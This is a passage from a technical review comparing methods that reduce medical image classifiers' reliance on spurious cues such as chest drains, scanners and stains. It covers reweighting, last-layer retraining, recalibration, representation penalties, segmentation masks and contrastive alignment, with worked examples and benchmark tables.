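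On four non-medical benchmarks, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

### Retraining only the head

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, assumes that ordinary training has already produced useful features and that the fault lies in how the head combines them. It freezes the encoder and fits a new head to a small balanced set. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

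1. Take a validation set with cue labels, keep every case in the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
2. Fit a regularised linear head, and choose the strength of the regularisation by worst-group accuracy on a held-out half of the validation set.
3. Refit the head on the whole balanced set.
4. Repeat with ten different random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

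The original method starts from an encoder already trained with ERM on the biased data. When the encoder is a frozen foundation model, the method amounts to a linear probe trained on group-balanced data. Its main limit is that every group must be cut to the size of the smallest. Delzer and Bender also advise against reusing the encoder's training data, but this matters less if the encoder has never seen the task data.

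Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, remove the need for cue labels when fitting the head. They train a model by ERM on 80% of the data and retrain its head on the other 20%, where each case gets a weight of

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first model gave the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for rare classes, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted cases. A penalty keeps the new head close to the old one.

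In the four-group example, the best ERM predictor gives the correct label a much lower probability in misaligned cases than in aligned ones. Setting $\gamma$ to about 3.3 gives the four groups equal total weight without anyone having to label drains. But a misleading sign of disease also lowers the probability of the correct label, so cases with a misleading sign are also weighted more heavily. In the weighted data, the sign is right only 61% of the time instead of 80%, so a head fitted to this data would rely too little on the real evidence of disease.

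Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether retraining the head has any benefit beyond that of balancing the groups. On four non-medical benchmarks, they varied the group balance in both stages of training. Retraining the head improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the new head's training data were better balanced than the first model's. They argue that automatic feature reweighting works for the same reason, because its weights indirectly balance the groups.

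### Which labels each method needs

| Method | Cases that count more | Cue labels for training | Cue labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights or sampling | Those in small groups | All cases | Validation set |
| Group DRO | Those in groups with a high loss | All cases | Validation set |
| Just Train Twice | The first model's errors | None | Validation set |
| Deep feature reweighting | Those in small groups, for the head only | A small balanced set | Validation set |
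| Automatic feature reweighting | Those the first model predicted badly, for the head only | None | Validation set |
| Class balancing | Those in rare classes | None | Sometimes none |

The last column shows that methods described as needing "no group labels" often still need them for tuning. Just Train Twice needs values for $T$ and $\lambda$, and automatic feature reweighting needs values for $\gamma$ and its penalty. Both teams chose these values by worst-group accuracy on validation cases with cue labels. On a validation set with the usual mix of patients, average accuracy favours the drain rule, so a developer who used it to tune Just Train Twice could end up with $\lambda = 1$, which is ERM.

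The validation set also needs enough misaligned cases. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the 1,000 invented patients for validation, each misaligned group has ten patients, and one patient changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this kind of scarcity made the choice of settings unreliable.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) partly address this problem by choosing the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst class. Across six datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below that of the best available choice, compared with 15.0 points below when settings were chosen by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Worst-class accuracy is low when a model performs poorly on a rare disease, but it can be high when a model relies on a shortcut. In the drain example, the drain rule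 is 90% accurate in both classes and the sign rule 80%, so choosing by worst-class accuracy would lead to the drain rule.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, covered 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, four of them medical. In its hardest setting, cue labels are unavailable, so methods designed for groups treat each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in that setting. MIMIC-CXR is another public collection of chest X-rays, CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from different sites, and MIMICNotes uses clinical notes to predict death.

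| Dataset | ERM | Class resampling | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 83.8% | 80.2% |

The large gain on CheXpert comes mostly from balancing the classes, since plain class resampling achieves nearly all of it. Of the four medical datasets, Yang and colleagues list only CXRMultisite as containing a spurious correlation, and the methods in the table gained at most 11 points on it. They gained nothing on MIMIC-CXR, where neither class imbalance nor a spurious correlation was the main problem.

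Another of their experiments supports leaving the encoder alone. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, but balancing the data while the network learned its features lowered it by 0.3 points.

Class balancing does nothing for the 1,000 invented patients, because half of them are already ill. It can also make a shortcut more useful for predicting illness. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that 90% of the ill and 10% of the well have drains. Then 90 ill patients and 90 well ones have drains, so 50% of patients with drains are ill. If the developer balances the classes by keeping only 100 of the well patients, about ten of those have drains, and the share of patients with drains who are ill rises to about 90%.

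LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed similar harm in bird photographs. Discarding images from the larger class removed most of its few misaligned examples and lowered worst-group accuracy. On two datasets with rarer classes, upsampling and upweighting helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, probably because the networks overfitted the few misaligned cases in the rare class. Stopping early reduced the damage, as did discarding some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one. Hill and colleagues found that balancing classes only when training a new linear head avoided the collapse.

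### Tests on medical foundation models

Nadir and colleagues compared several remedies on their pneumothorax task. The test set had many more misaligned films than the training set and included at least 416 films in every group.

| Method | Encoder | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 35.6% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe with group weights | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 71.0% | 80.0% |
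| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 71.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 69.3% |
| Contrastive adapters | CLIP, frozen | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 73.0% | 80.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the methods that use BiomedCLIP. The other encoders had learned from everyday images, so their lower scores may be weak evidence about the remedies. Simple group weights doubled worst-group accuracy, even though the cue labels were partly wrong. But the plain probe did suspiciously badly. It reached only 75.9% on test films weighted to the same proportions as the training films, where a rule that used only the device would be right about 97% of the time. The test films probably differed from the training films in some other way, and the weights may have helped correct for that difference too.

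Contrastive adapters and SpurCon both train a small network on top of the frozen encoder, using pairs of cases. For a case $i$ and another case $p$ with the same label, the pair's loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, $a$ runs over the other cases in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. Minimising this loss brings the pair together and pushes the other cases away. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, apply it to cases that share a label but lie far apart in the encoder's representation, which often means that they differ in the cue. No training case needs a cue label. Their starting point was that lighter adaptation can itself do damage. On a hair-colour task, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% without any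 training and 11.9% with a linear probe. Across nine non-medical benchmarks, contrastive adapters improved on the untrained model by 8.5 to 56.0 points.

SpurCon uses predicted cue labels and patient identities to weight pairs of films. A pair gets the most weight when both films come from the same patient with the same diagnosis but only one shows a device. This is a sensible way to isolate the device, although the lung may also have changed between the two films. The method beat simple group weights by two points, which is about the sampling error for a group of 416 films. Its final head also used group weights.

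Nadir and colleagues also tried to detect melanoma in skin images, with rulers as the spurious cue. The plain probe's worst-group accuracy was 0%, mostly because of the rarity of melanoma and the decision threshold rather than reliance on rulers. Its overall accuracy of 98.2% is exactly what a model would get by calling every lesion benign, and its AUROC of 0.863 was higher than SpurCon's 0.848. Group weights raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6% and lowered the AUROC to 0.835.

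*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) tested group DRO on five frozen encoders, using mammograms pooled from ten collections and treating each collection as a group. With MammoCLIP, an encoder pretrained on mammograms, group DRO raised the average F1 score for breast density from 0.59 to 0.66 and halved the spread of scores across collections. For diagnosis, it lowered the average F1 score from 0.65 to 0.57. The other encoders showed much the same pattern, except MedCLIP, whose scores did not change.

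The team suspects that the diagnosis results suffered because some collections lack whole categories, such as benign cases. The choice of groups may also have contributed, because giving a collection more weight doesn't weaken the link between that collection and its most common diagnosis. Breaking that link would require grouping by both collection and diagnosis, and some of those groups would be empty.

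### What a new head leaves in place

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined deep feature reweighting on skin images. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. To fill the empty group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

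| Group | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new head detected far more cancers but raised more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. It was also much more accurate on images with patches, both benign and malignant. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real. A head that could distinguish pasted patches from real ones could have used that difference as a new shortcut, even though the data was meant to remove the old one.

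Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image activated individual neurons in the last layer before the head. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and the new head had switched off many of the patch neurons. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Such maps are imperfect evidence of what a neuron responds to. If they are right here, no linear head could use these neurons' response to the lesion without also using their response to the patch, because it gives each neuron one weight for all images.

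## Penalising or correcting the use of a known cue

Rebalancing works only if the data contain misaligned cases. A developer who has identified the cue can also correct the scores of patients who show it, add a loss term that penalises its use, or teach the model where in the image the disease is.

### How ordinary training builds the drain into the scores

Kina and Petersen treat the drain shortcut as a problem of calibration. ERM tends to calibrate a model separately within each group it can recognise, so the average score in a group matches the share of ill patients in that group. If $R$ is the predicted risk, $G$ is the group (drain or no drain) and $\pi_g$ is the disease rate in group $g$, then

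$$E[R \mid G=g] = \pi_g$$

In Kina and Petersen's training data, 75% of the cases were aligned, meaning that the patient had both the disease and a drain, or neither. If half the patients are ill, the disease rate is 75% among patients with drains and 25% among the rest. Two patients whose lungs look equally suspicious then get different scores if only one has a drain. On test films where half of each group is ill, the scores are too high for patients with drains and too low for those without. Kina and Petersen observed this pattern in a head trained on the frozen encoder MedImageInsight.

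A rough calculation shows how much of the failure this explains. Suppose the evidence from the lungs follows bell curves of equal width and would alone give an AUROC of 0.73. At these disease rates, a calibrated model that also used the drain would score about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on misaligned ones. The fully fine-tuned DenseNet scored 0.995 and 0.226, which is fairly close. If the lungs alone gave 0.82, a plausible figure for the frozen encoders, the misaligned AUROC would be about 0.39. The heads on MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight scored 0.568 and 0.642, so they seem to have used the drain less than their training data justified.

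### Moving both groups to the same disease rate

If the scores in each group reflect that group's disease rate, a developer can convert them all to a common rate $\pi^*$. For a score $r$ in group $g$, the corrected score $f_g(r)$ has the odds

$$\frac{f_g(r)}{1-f_g(r)} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \cdot \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

The formula multiplies the odds of disease in each group by a constant specific to that group. Lowering a rate from 75% to 50% divides the odds by 3, and raising a rate from 25% to 50% multiplies them by 3.

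| Original score | Corrected, with a drain (75% ill) | Corrected, without a drain (25% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.75 with a drain and a score of 0.25 without one both become 0.50, because each was just the average for its group and reflected no evidence from the lungs. A score of 0.90 with a drain becomes 0.75.

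In the example of 1,000 invented patients, the disease rate is 90% among those with a drain and 10% among those without. Before correction, the best predictor gives a risk of 97% to patients with both the drain and the sign, 69% to those with only the drain, 31% to those with only the sign, and 3% to those with neither. Correcting to a 50% disease rate removes the drain's effect completely, so patients with the sign get 80% and patients without it get 20%, with or without a drain. The AUROC rises from 0 to 0.80 on misaligned cases and falls from 1 to 0.80 on aligned cases. Group weights give the same corrected probabilities but require training a new model.

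Changing $\pi^*$ multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it affects which patients exceed a fixed decision threshold but not how the model ranks them.

Because real networks are not perfectly calibrated, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation films instead of applying the formula to the raw scores. They use a standard method called beta calibration and weight the films so that ill and well patients count equally. They leave the encoder and head unchanged.

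### Penalising unequal scores during training

Their second method adds a penalty to the loss. It compares the average scores of patients with and without drains, separately for the ill ($Y=1$) and the well ($Y=0$):

$$L_{\text{match}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_G\big(E[R \mid G, Y=1]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_G\big(E[R \mid G, Y=0]\big)$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation across the groups, which for two groups is half the difference between their average scores. Suppose that ill patients score 0.85 on average with a drain and 0.55 without one, and that well patients score 0.45 and 0.15. Both differences are 0.30, so the penalty is 0.15. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, and the developer chooses $\lambda$.

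A small training batch may contain no misaligned patients, so the averages can't be compared. The basic version of the method then skips the affected part of the penalty. A dataset-wide version stores the scores of all training films and computes the averages from them, but only the films in the current batch change the weights.

Score matching is a weaker condition than conditional invariance because it only requires the average scores to be equal. If all ill patients with drains scored 0.7, while half of those without drains scored 0.95 and the other half 0.45, the penalty for ill patients would still be zero.

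Equal average scores also conflict with calibration in each group. Let $a$ be the average score of ill patients and $b$ that of well patients, the same with and without drains. Calibration at rates of 75% and 25% requires

$$0.75a + 0.25b = 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25a + 0.75b = 0.25$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a perfect classifier. In research on algorithmic fairness, Kleinberg et al. and Pleiss et al. proved the general result that an imperfect model can't have both properties whenever disease rates differ between groups. Kina and Petersen avoid the conflict by asking for calibration to the same rate in every group. At a rate of 50%, averages of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy both conditions.

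This correction makes scores less accurate on the ward the data came from. If 75% of patients with drains there are ill, a calibrated score of 0.90 is a patient's true risk, and the corrected 0.75 understates it. A doctor who wants a probability for that ward therefore needs the original score, but a system that decides whose film a radiologist reads first should use the corrected one, because the original moves treated patients up the queue.

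### What the corrections achieved

Kina and Petersen tested both methods on CheXpert and on SIIM-ACR, another public collection of chest X-rays. The table leaves out some of their variants.

| Model and data | Correction | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | None | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.368 |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
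| MedSigLIP, frozen, CheXpert | None | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.694 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen, CheXpert | Recalibration | 0.757 | 0.874 | 0.811 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen, CheXpert | Dataset-wide penalty | 0.681 | 0.857 | 0.759 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen, CheXpert | None | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.749 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen, CheXpert | Recalibration | 0.730 | 0.893 | 0.803 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen, CheXpert | Dataset-wide penalty | 0.773 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
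| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | None | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.660 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | Recalibration | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.803 |

These are large gains on misaligned cases for very little work. Recalibration also achieved a higher harmonic mean than deep feature reweighting on all three CheXpert models.

Recalibration cannot improve how well the model reads lungs, though. Each correction curve is monotone, so a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. The order of patients within each group therefore stays the same, and so does the AUROC among patients without drains. Recalibration only shifts the two groups relative to each other, which has the same effect as giving each its own decision threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.50 on the corrected scores is equivalent to thresholds on the original scores of 0.75 for patients with drains and 0.25 for those without. The lower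 threshold flags more untreated pneumothoraces, but also more healthy patients without drains.

The DenseNet result does show that the network had learned something about the disease. If its scores carried no information about disease within either group, the aligned and misaligned AUROCs would add up to 1, because any shift that raised one would lower the other equally. They added up to 1.22 before the correction and 1.46 after it. Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut damages the head and leaves the representation intact. The claim about the head is well supported, but the claim about the representation would need a comparison with a DenseNet fine-tuned on balanced films, which they do not report. The network may well have lost some useful features when it was fine-tuned on the biased films.

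For both frozen encoders, the corrected models do better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. A correction that removed only the drain's influence should make the two figures roughly equal, so the corrections probably went too far. Chance could explain part of the gap, because each of the four groups has only 25 test films, and the agreement between the encoders adds little because they share those films. But recalibrating the MedSigLIP head after score matching widened the gap further, to an AUROC of 0.577 on aligned cases and 0.912 on misaligned ones. Kina and Petersen note that recalibration makes score-matched models slightly worse and leave the reason to future work. One possible reason is that the validation films differ from the test films. They chose the penalty strength by the harmonic mean on validation films, which favours equal AUROCs, but the balance did not hold on the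 test films. On SIIM-ACR, the error was in the opposite direction, with the aligned figure staying higher after correction.

Kina and Petersen also do not report how well calibrated the scores are after correction, which is odd for a method based on calibration. AUROC cannot substitute for a measure of calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that AUROC often overstates how reliable a model's scores are in practice, especially when calibration is imperfect or the conditions of use differ from those of development.

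### Knowing whether a new patient has a drain

Score matching needs drain labels only during training, whereas recalibration needs one for every new patient, because drain status determines which of two curves applies. In the worked example, an untreated patient with a score of 0.50 should move up to 0.75. If the system mistakenly records a drain, the score drops to 0.25, a ninefold error in the odds that harms the patients the correction was supposed to help. Missing a drain raises a treated patient's score and moves them up the queue. The small drains that Pedersen and colleagues found in films labelled "no drain" would cause errors of this second kind.

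The CheXpert experiments probably understate the problem, because Kina and Petersen kept only the films their drain classifier was most confident about, with cut-offs at the lowest and highest tenths of its validation scores. A hospital can't discard the uncertain films. It could ask the radiographer to record any drain when taking the X-ray, which would be more reliable than a classifier but adds a step that someone can forget.

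Even with perfect drain labels, recalibration applies the same curve to every patient with a drain. A thick tube across the middle of the lung may raise the model's score a lot, while a thin one in the corner of the film may hardly change it. The correction may then be too small for the first patient and too large for the second. Reducing the model's own response to the drain would avoid this.

### Limiting the response to a cue's direction

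Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe a penalty that does so. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction the representation moves when a drain is present, and let $s(z)$ be the model's output before its conversion to a probability. The simplest version of the penalty measures how steeply the output changes along $v$ and adds the square of that slope to the training loss:

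$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\, E\big[(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)^2\big]$$

For a linear head with weights $w$, the slope is $w \cdot v$. Suppose adding a drain moves the representation by 2 units along $v$. If $w \cdot v$ is 1.1, the drain raises the log-odds by 2.2, which multiplies the odds of disease by 9. If the penalty reduces $w \cdot v$ to 0.1, the drain multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the encoder is frozen, its representation still encodes the drain. Another version of the penalty multiplies the slope by how far each film's representation extends along $v$, so films with a strong drain signal count more.

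The team tested this on CheXpert in the most extreme case, where the presence of a drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax in the training data. The 1,152 training films came from 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 patients with neither. Reweighting could not have helped, because there were no patients with only one of the two to upweight. The team trained a linear head on RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder pretrained on radiographs, and tested it on 100 patients, 25 from each combination of drain and disease.

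To find $v$, they took 600 other films, 150 from each of the four groups, and subtracted the average representation of films without drains from the average of those with drains. Both sets had equal numbers of ill and well patients, so the difference should reflect the drain and not the disease. It could still include some other effects of treatment, such as a partly re-expanded lung.

They also tried to find the cue without naming it in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split RAD-DINO's output into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated ill from well patients in the training films. For each feature, they gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five films that activated it most and had the model rate from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be spurious. In one prompt, they stated that every pneumothorax in the training data came with a drain. In the other, they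 did not mention drains and asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of disease. The model selected 24 features with the first prompt and 38 with the second, with 18 in common. Both sets included features for drains crossing the lung, and the second also included features for electrocardiogram leads, text printed on the film and the edges of the image.

The team then used the selected features as a drain detector. For ill and well patients separately, they compared the 40% of films on which these features were most active with the 40% on which they were least active. The average difference gave one direction, and the main patterns of variation around it gave further directions. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle, or because the extra directions captured other cues.

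Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for the plain head and 56.0% for a head trained on balanced data. Penalising the direction found from drain labels closed most of this gap, as did the older method of erasing that direction from the representation before training the head. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used several directions that the language model chose.

This is good evidence that a penalty can work where the training data contains no misaligned cases. But the worst-group accuracy of 56.0% means that 14 of 25 patients were classified correctly, and random guessing would get about half right. One patient more or less would change the figure by four points. The penalty removed much of the damage caused by relying on the drain, but the classifier still detected collapsed lungs poorly and would fail the illustrative specification for a pneumothorax classifier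 by a wide margin.

The search for the cue also relied indirectly on drain labels. The language model saw no such labels, but the team computed the directions from 600 films chosen to include equal numbers of patients with and without drains. They also picked the strength of the penalty and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation films. A developer would need drain labels for both steps, and anyone who has 600 balanced films could simply train a head on them, which is worth trying first.

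### Teaching the model where the disease is

A label such as "pneumothorax" applies to the whole film, so it links the disease to the tube as much as to the lung. If a radiologist outlines the collapsed area and the network learns to mark it, pixels showing the tube elsewhere in the film become examples of what not to mark, even if the developer doesn't know about the tube.

In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) compared three levels of annotation detail: a label for the whole image, a box around the abnormality, and a mask that traces its outline. For chest films they used SIIM-ACR, which has 12,047 images, 2,669 of them with a pneumothorax. They also trained models to recognise melanoma on 1,822 skin images in which seven cues, including hair, rulers and dark corners, correlated with the diagnosis.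 The table gives the AUROC on misaligned chest films and on skin images where the correlations were reversed. It also gives their estimate of the cost of annotating 10,000 positive images, at one second per click and $100 an hour.

| Supervision | Extra annotation cost | Chest films | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the whole image | None | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Box | $280 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
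| Mask | $12,200 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

Overall AUROC on the chest films also rose, from 0.909 with image labels to 0.933 with masks. Remedies rarely improve both overall and misaligned AUROC. Recalibration reduced accuracy on aligned cases, and its misaligned AUROC on SIIM-ACR was 0.731, compared with 0.820 for masks, although the test films were different.

The masks may not account for all of the gain. The models trained on boxes and masks used a different network and learning rate from the models trained on image labels, and their training images were randomly distorted. The difference between boxes and masks is cleaner evidence, because those models shared a design.

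A developer may not need thousands of masks. With 600 training films, half of them showing a pneumothorax, the misaligned AUROC was 0.656, 20 points above that of the model trained on image labels. By the same estimate, tracing 300 outlines takes less than four hours longer than giving 300 labels. The AUROC rose to 0.701 with about 1,100 films and to 0.749 with 2,200. Using unlabelled films as well, or making the representations of diseased pixels more similar, added two to four points with 600 films and little or nothing with 2,200.

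### Guiding a classifier's heat map

Some methods keep the ordinary classifier and use masks only to influence which parts of the image it relies on. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, start from a heat map of the evidence for a diagnosis. At each position $i$ in the image,

$$H_i = \sum_c w_c\, F_{c,i}$$

where $F_{c,i}$ is the strength of feature $c$ at that position and $w_c$ is the head's weight for it. The method sets negative values to zero and rescales the map. A second network learns to tell these heat maps from real outlines of the lungs, and the classifier gets a penalty whenever the second network can spot its map as a fake. After training, the developer discards the second network, so the finished classifier needs no masks and runs as fast as before.

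The team measured the share of the heat map that falls outside the lungs. If $M_i$ is 1 inside the lungs and 0 elsewhere, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_i H_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

In a DenseNet-121 that classified chest films as COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity or normal, the share fell from 0.325 to 0.270. The F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the proportion of predictions that changed when the image was rotated fell from 0.118 to 0.098. Eight other networks improved by similar amounts.

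These results provide little evidence about shortcuts. The training penalised heat maps that looked unlike a lung mask, so a smaller share outside the lungs was expected. All the images came from one public collection, and the team did not test misaligned cases. The way they prepared the data may even have added a cue. To get 5,000 images per category, they made rotated, flipped, brightened or blurred copies of images in the two rarest categories and removed images from the other two. About 73% of the viral pneumonia images were therefore altered copies, compared with none of the normal ones. A classifier could have learned to associate blur or tilt with viral pneumonia, and a heat map confined to the lungs would not reveal this. The team also reports splitting the data after making the copies, so versions of the same X-ray could be in both the training and test sets.

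Lung masks would not have stopped a model from relying on chest drains. A drain for a pneumothorax usually lies over the lung on the X-ray, so it falls inside the mask. A model could base its prediction entirely on the drain and still get a perfect score for using the lung region.

### When the cue and the disease overlap

The right region to mark depends on the task. *Learning To Focus* (2026), which proposes a similar penalty, gives the examples of the lungs for pneumonia, the edge of the lesion for grading skin lesions and the affected bone for a bone tumour. A mask that is too wide includes the cue, as a lung mask would include drains. In the skin images that Saab and colleagues used, boxes around the lesions covered roughly 50% more of the image than masks did, included more of the hair and rulers, and gave no improvement over plain labels.

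A mask that is too narrow can exclude real evidence. A large pneumothorax can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest, and a model confined to the pocket of air could not use that sign. Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that methods restricting a classifier to the abnormal region did no better than ERM on medical images, and that the rest of the image contained useful information. Widening the masks to cover everything relevant to the task improved these methods on data from other sources, but they also needed more training data to beat ERM. Batchuluun and colleagues saw a related problem in some of their misclassified films, where the heat map had shrunk to a small part of the lung.

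Differences in method may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the large gains from masks on SIIM-ACR. Saab and colleagues trained a network to segment the abnormality, using a correct label for every pixel. The methods that Parmar and colleagues tested discourage a classifier from using certain regions but don't specify what it should detect in the others.

A mask cannot separate a cue from a disease that occupies the same pixels. When Saab and colleagues checked which cues still affected their melanoma model, performance gaps were largest for those that overlapped the lesion most. Hair overlapped the lesion in every image that had it, gel bubbles in about half of the images that had them, and rulers in about a fifth. Dark corners, which rarely touched the lesion, had the smallest gap. The tip of a chest drain can likewise lie inside the pneumothorax it is meant to drain. Even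 a tube outside the mask indicates roughly where the pneumothorax is, so the model can still use it. Saab and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the misaligned AUROC stayed below the overall figure even with masks. They also suggest that treated pneumothoraces may be larger and easier to outline.

The limit is most severe for cues that are not confined to one part of the image. A scanner's noise or a laboratory's stain affects every pixel, diseased or not, so outlining the disease does not remove the cue.

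## Aligning representations across scanners, stains and hospitals

In pathology, researchers can isolate cues that cover the whole image by scanning the same glass slide on different machines, even years apart, because slides keep well. Both images show the same tissue, so any difference between their representations must come from the scanning. Training can then pull the two representations together without disease labels or a description of the scanner's signature.

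### Matched images of the same tissue

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method of this kind with published code. It uses PLISM, a public dataset made from a tissue microarray, which is a block holding small samples of 46 types of human tissue. PLISM's makers cut the block into thin sections, stained them with 13 versions of haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pink and purple stain, and scanned each on seven machines. This produced 91 whole-slide images, one for each combination of stain and scanner. A later release divides every image into the same 16,278 small tiles, so each tile has a counterpart in each of the other 90 images.

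Pairs that differ only in scanner match more closely than pairs that differ in stain. Two scans of one stained section show exactly the same cells. But nobody can stain one section 13 ways, so pairs with different stains come from neighbouring slices of the block, which have the same tissue architecture but not quite the same cells.

The SPECTRA team trained on the 50 combinations of five scanners and ten stains, and tested on the other 41, each of which included a scanner or stain not used in training.

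### Stopping the scanner from identifying the match

Each training step uses two randomly chosen combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 locations in the tissue. For each tile in the first combination, the model has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 tiles in the second. It then does the same for each tile in the second combination, searching among the tiles in the first.

All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so only the tissue can identify the correct match. This matters because the correct match never has the same combination of scanner and stain as the query. If the candidates came from a mixture of scanners, a model could rule out some wrong ones by recognising their scanner, and training would reward it for encoding a cue it should ignore.

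Let $z_i$ be the representation of the query tile and $z'_j$ that of candidate $j$. Leaving out some weights, the loss for the query has the same form as in contrastive adapters and SpurCon:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,\, z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,\, z'_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.07, and the fraction is the probability that the model gives the correct match. The following invented example has three candidates, and training raises only the similarity of the correct match.

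| Candidate | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | 0.60 | 30% | 0.80 | 88% |
| Similar tissue elsewhere | 0.65 | 62% | 0.65 | 10% |
| Different tissue | 0.50 | 7% | 0.50 | 1% |

The loss falls from 1.19 to 0.12. Because $\tau$ is small, a modest change in similarity has a large effect.

This loss can also remove the scanner's signature, because every representation has length 1 and whatever part of it describes the scanner is unavailable for describing tissue. This holds even if the signature adds the same amount to all the similarities and so cancels out of the fraction. Suppose the scanner took up half of each vector's squared length, in directions unrelated to tissue. The differences between the similarities in the example would halve, the probability of the correct match would drop from 88% to 69%, and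 the loss would triple to 0.38. A model can therefore lower its loss by using that space for tissue.

The weights left out of the formula apply differently to candidates of the query's tissue type than to the rest. They seem to matter little. In trials on five encoders, they changed the robustness index by less than 0.01 and lowered classification scores in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### A small update, stopped early

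SPECTRA updates the encoder with rank-32 LoRA in its attention blocks and the layers between them, adding trainable weights equal to 2.7% to 4.4% of the encoder's parameters. It merges the update into the original weights after training, so the adapted encoder can directly replace the old one. In trials with ranks from 8 to 128, higher ranks gave no consistent benefit.

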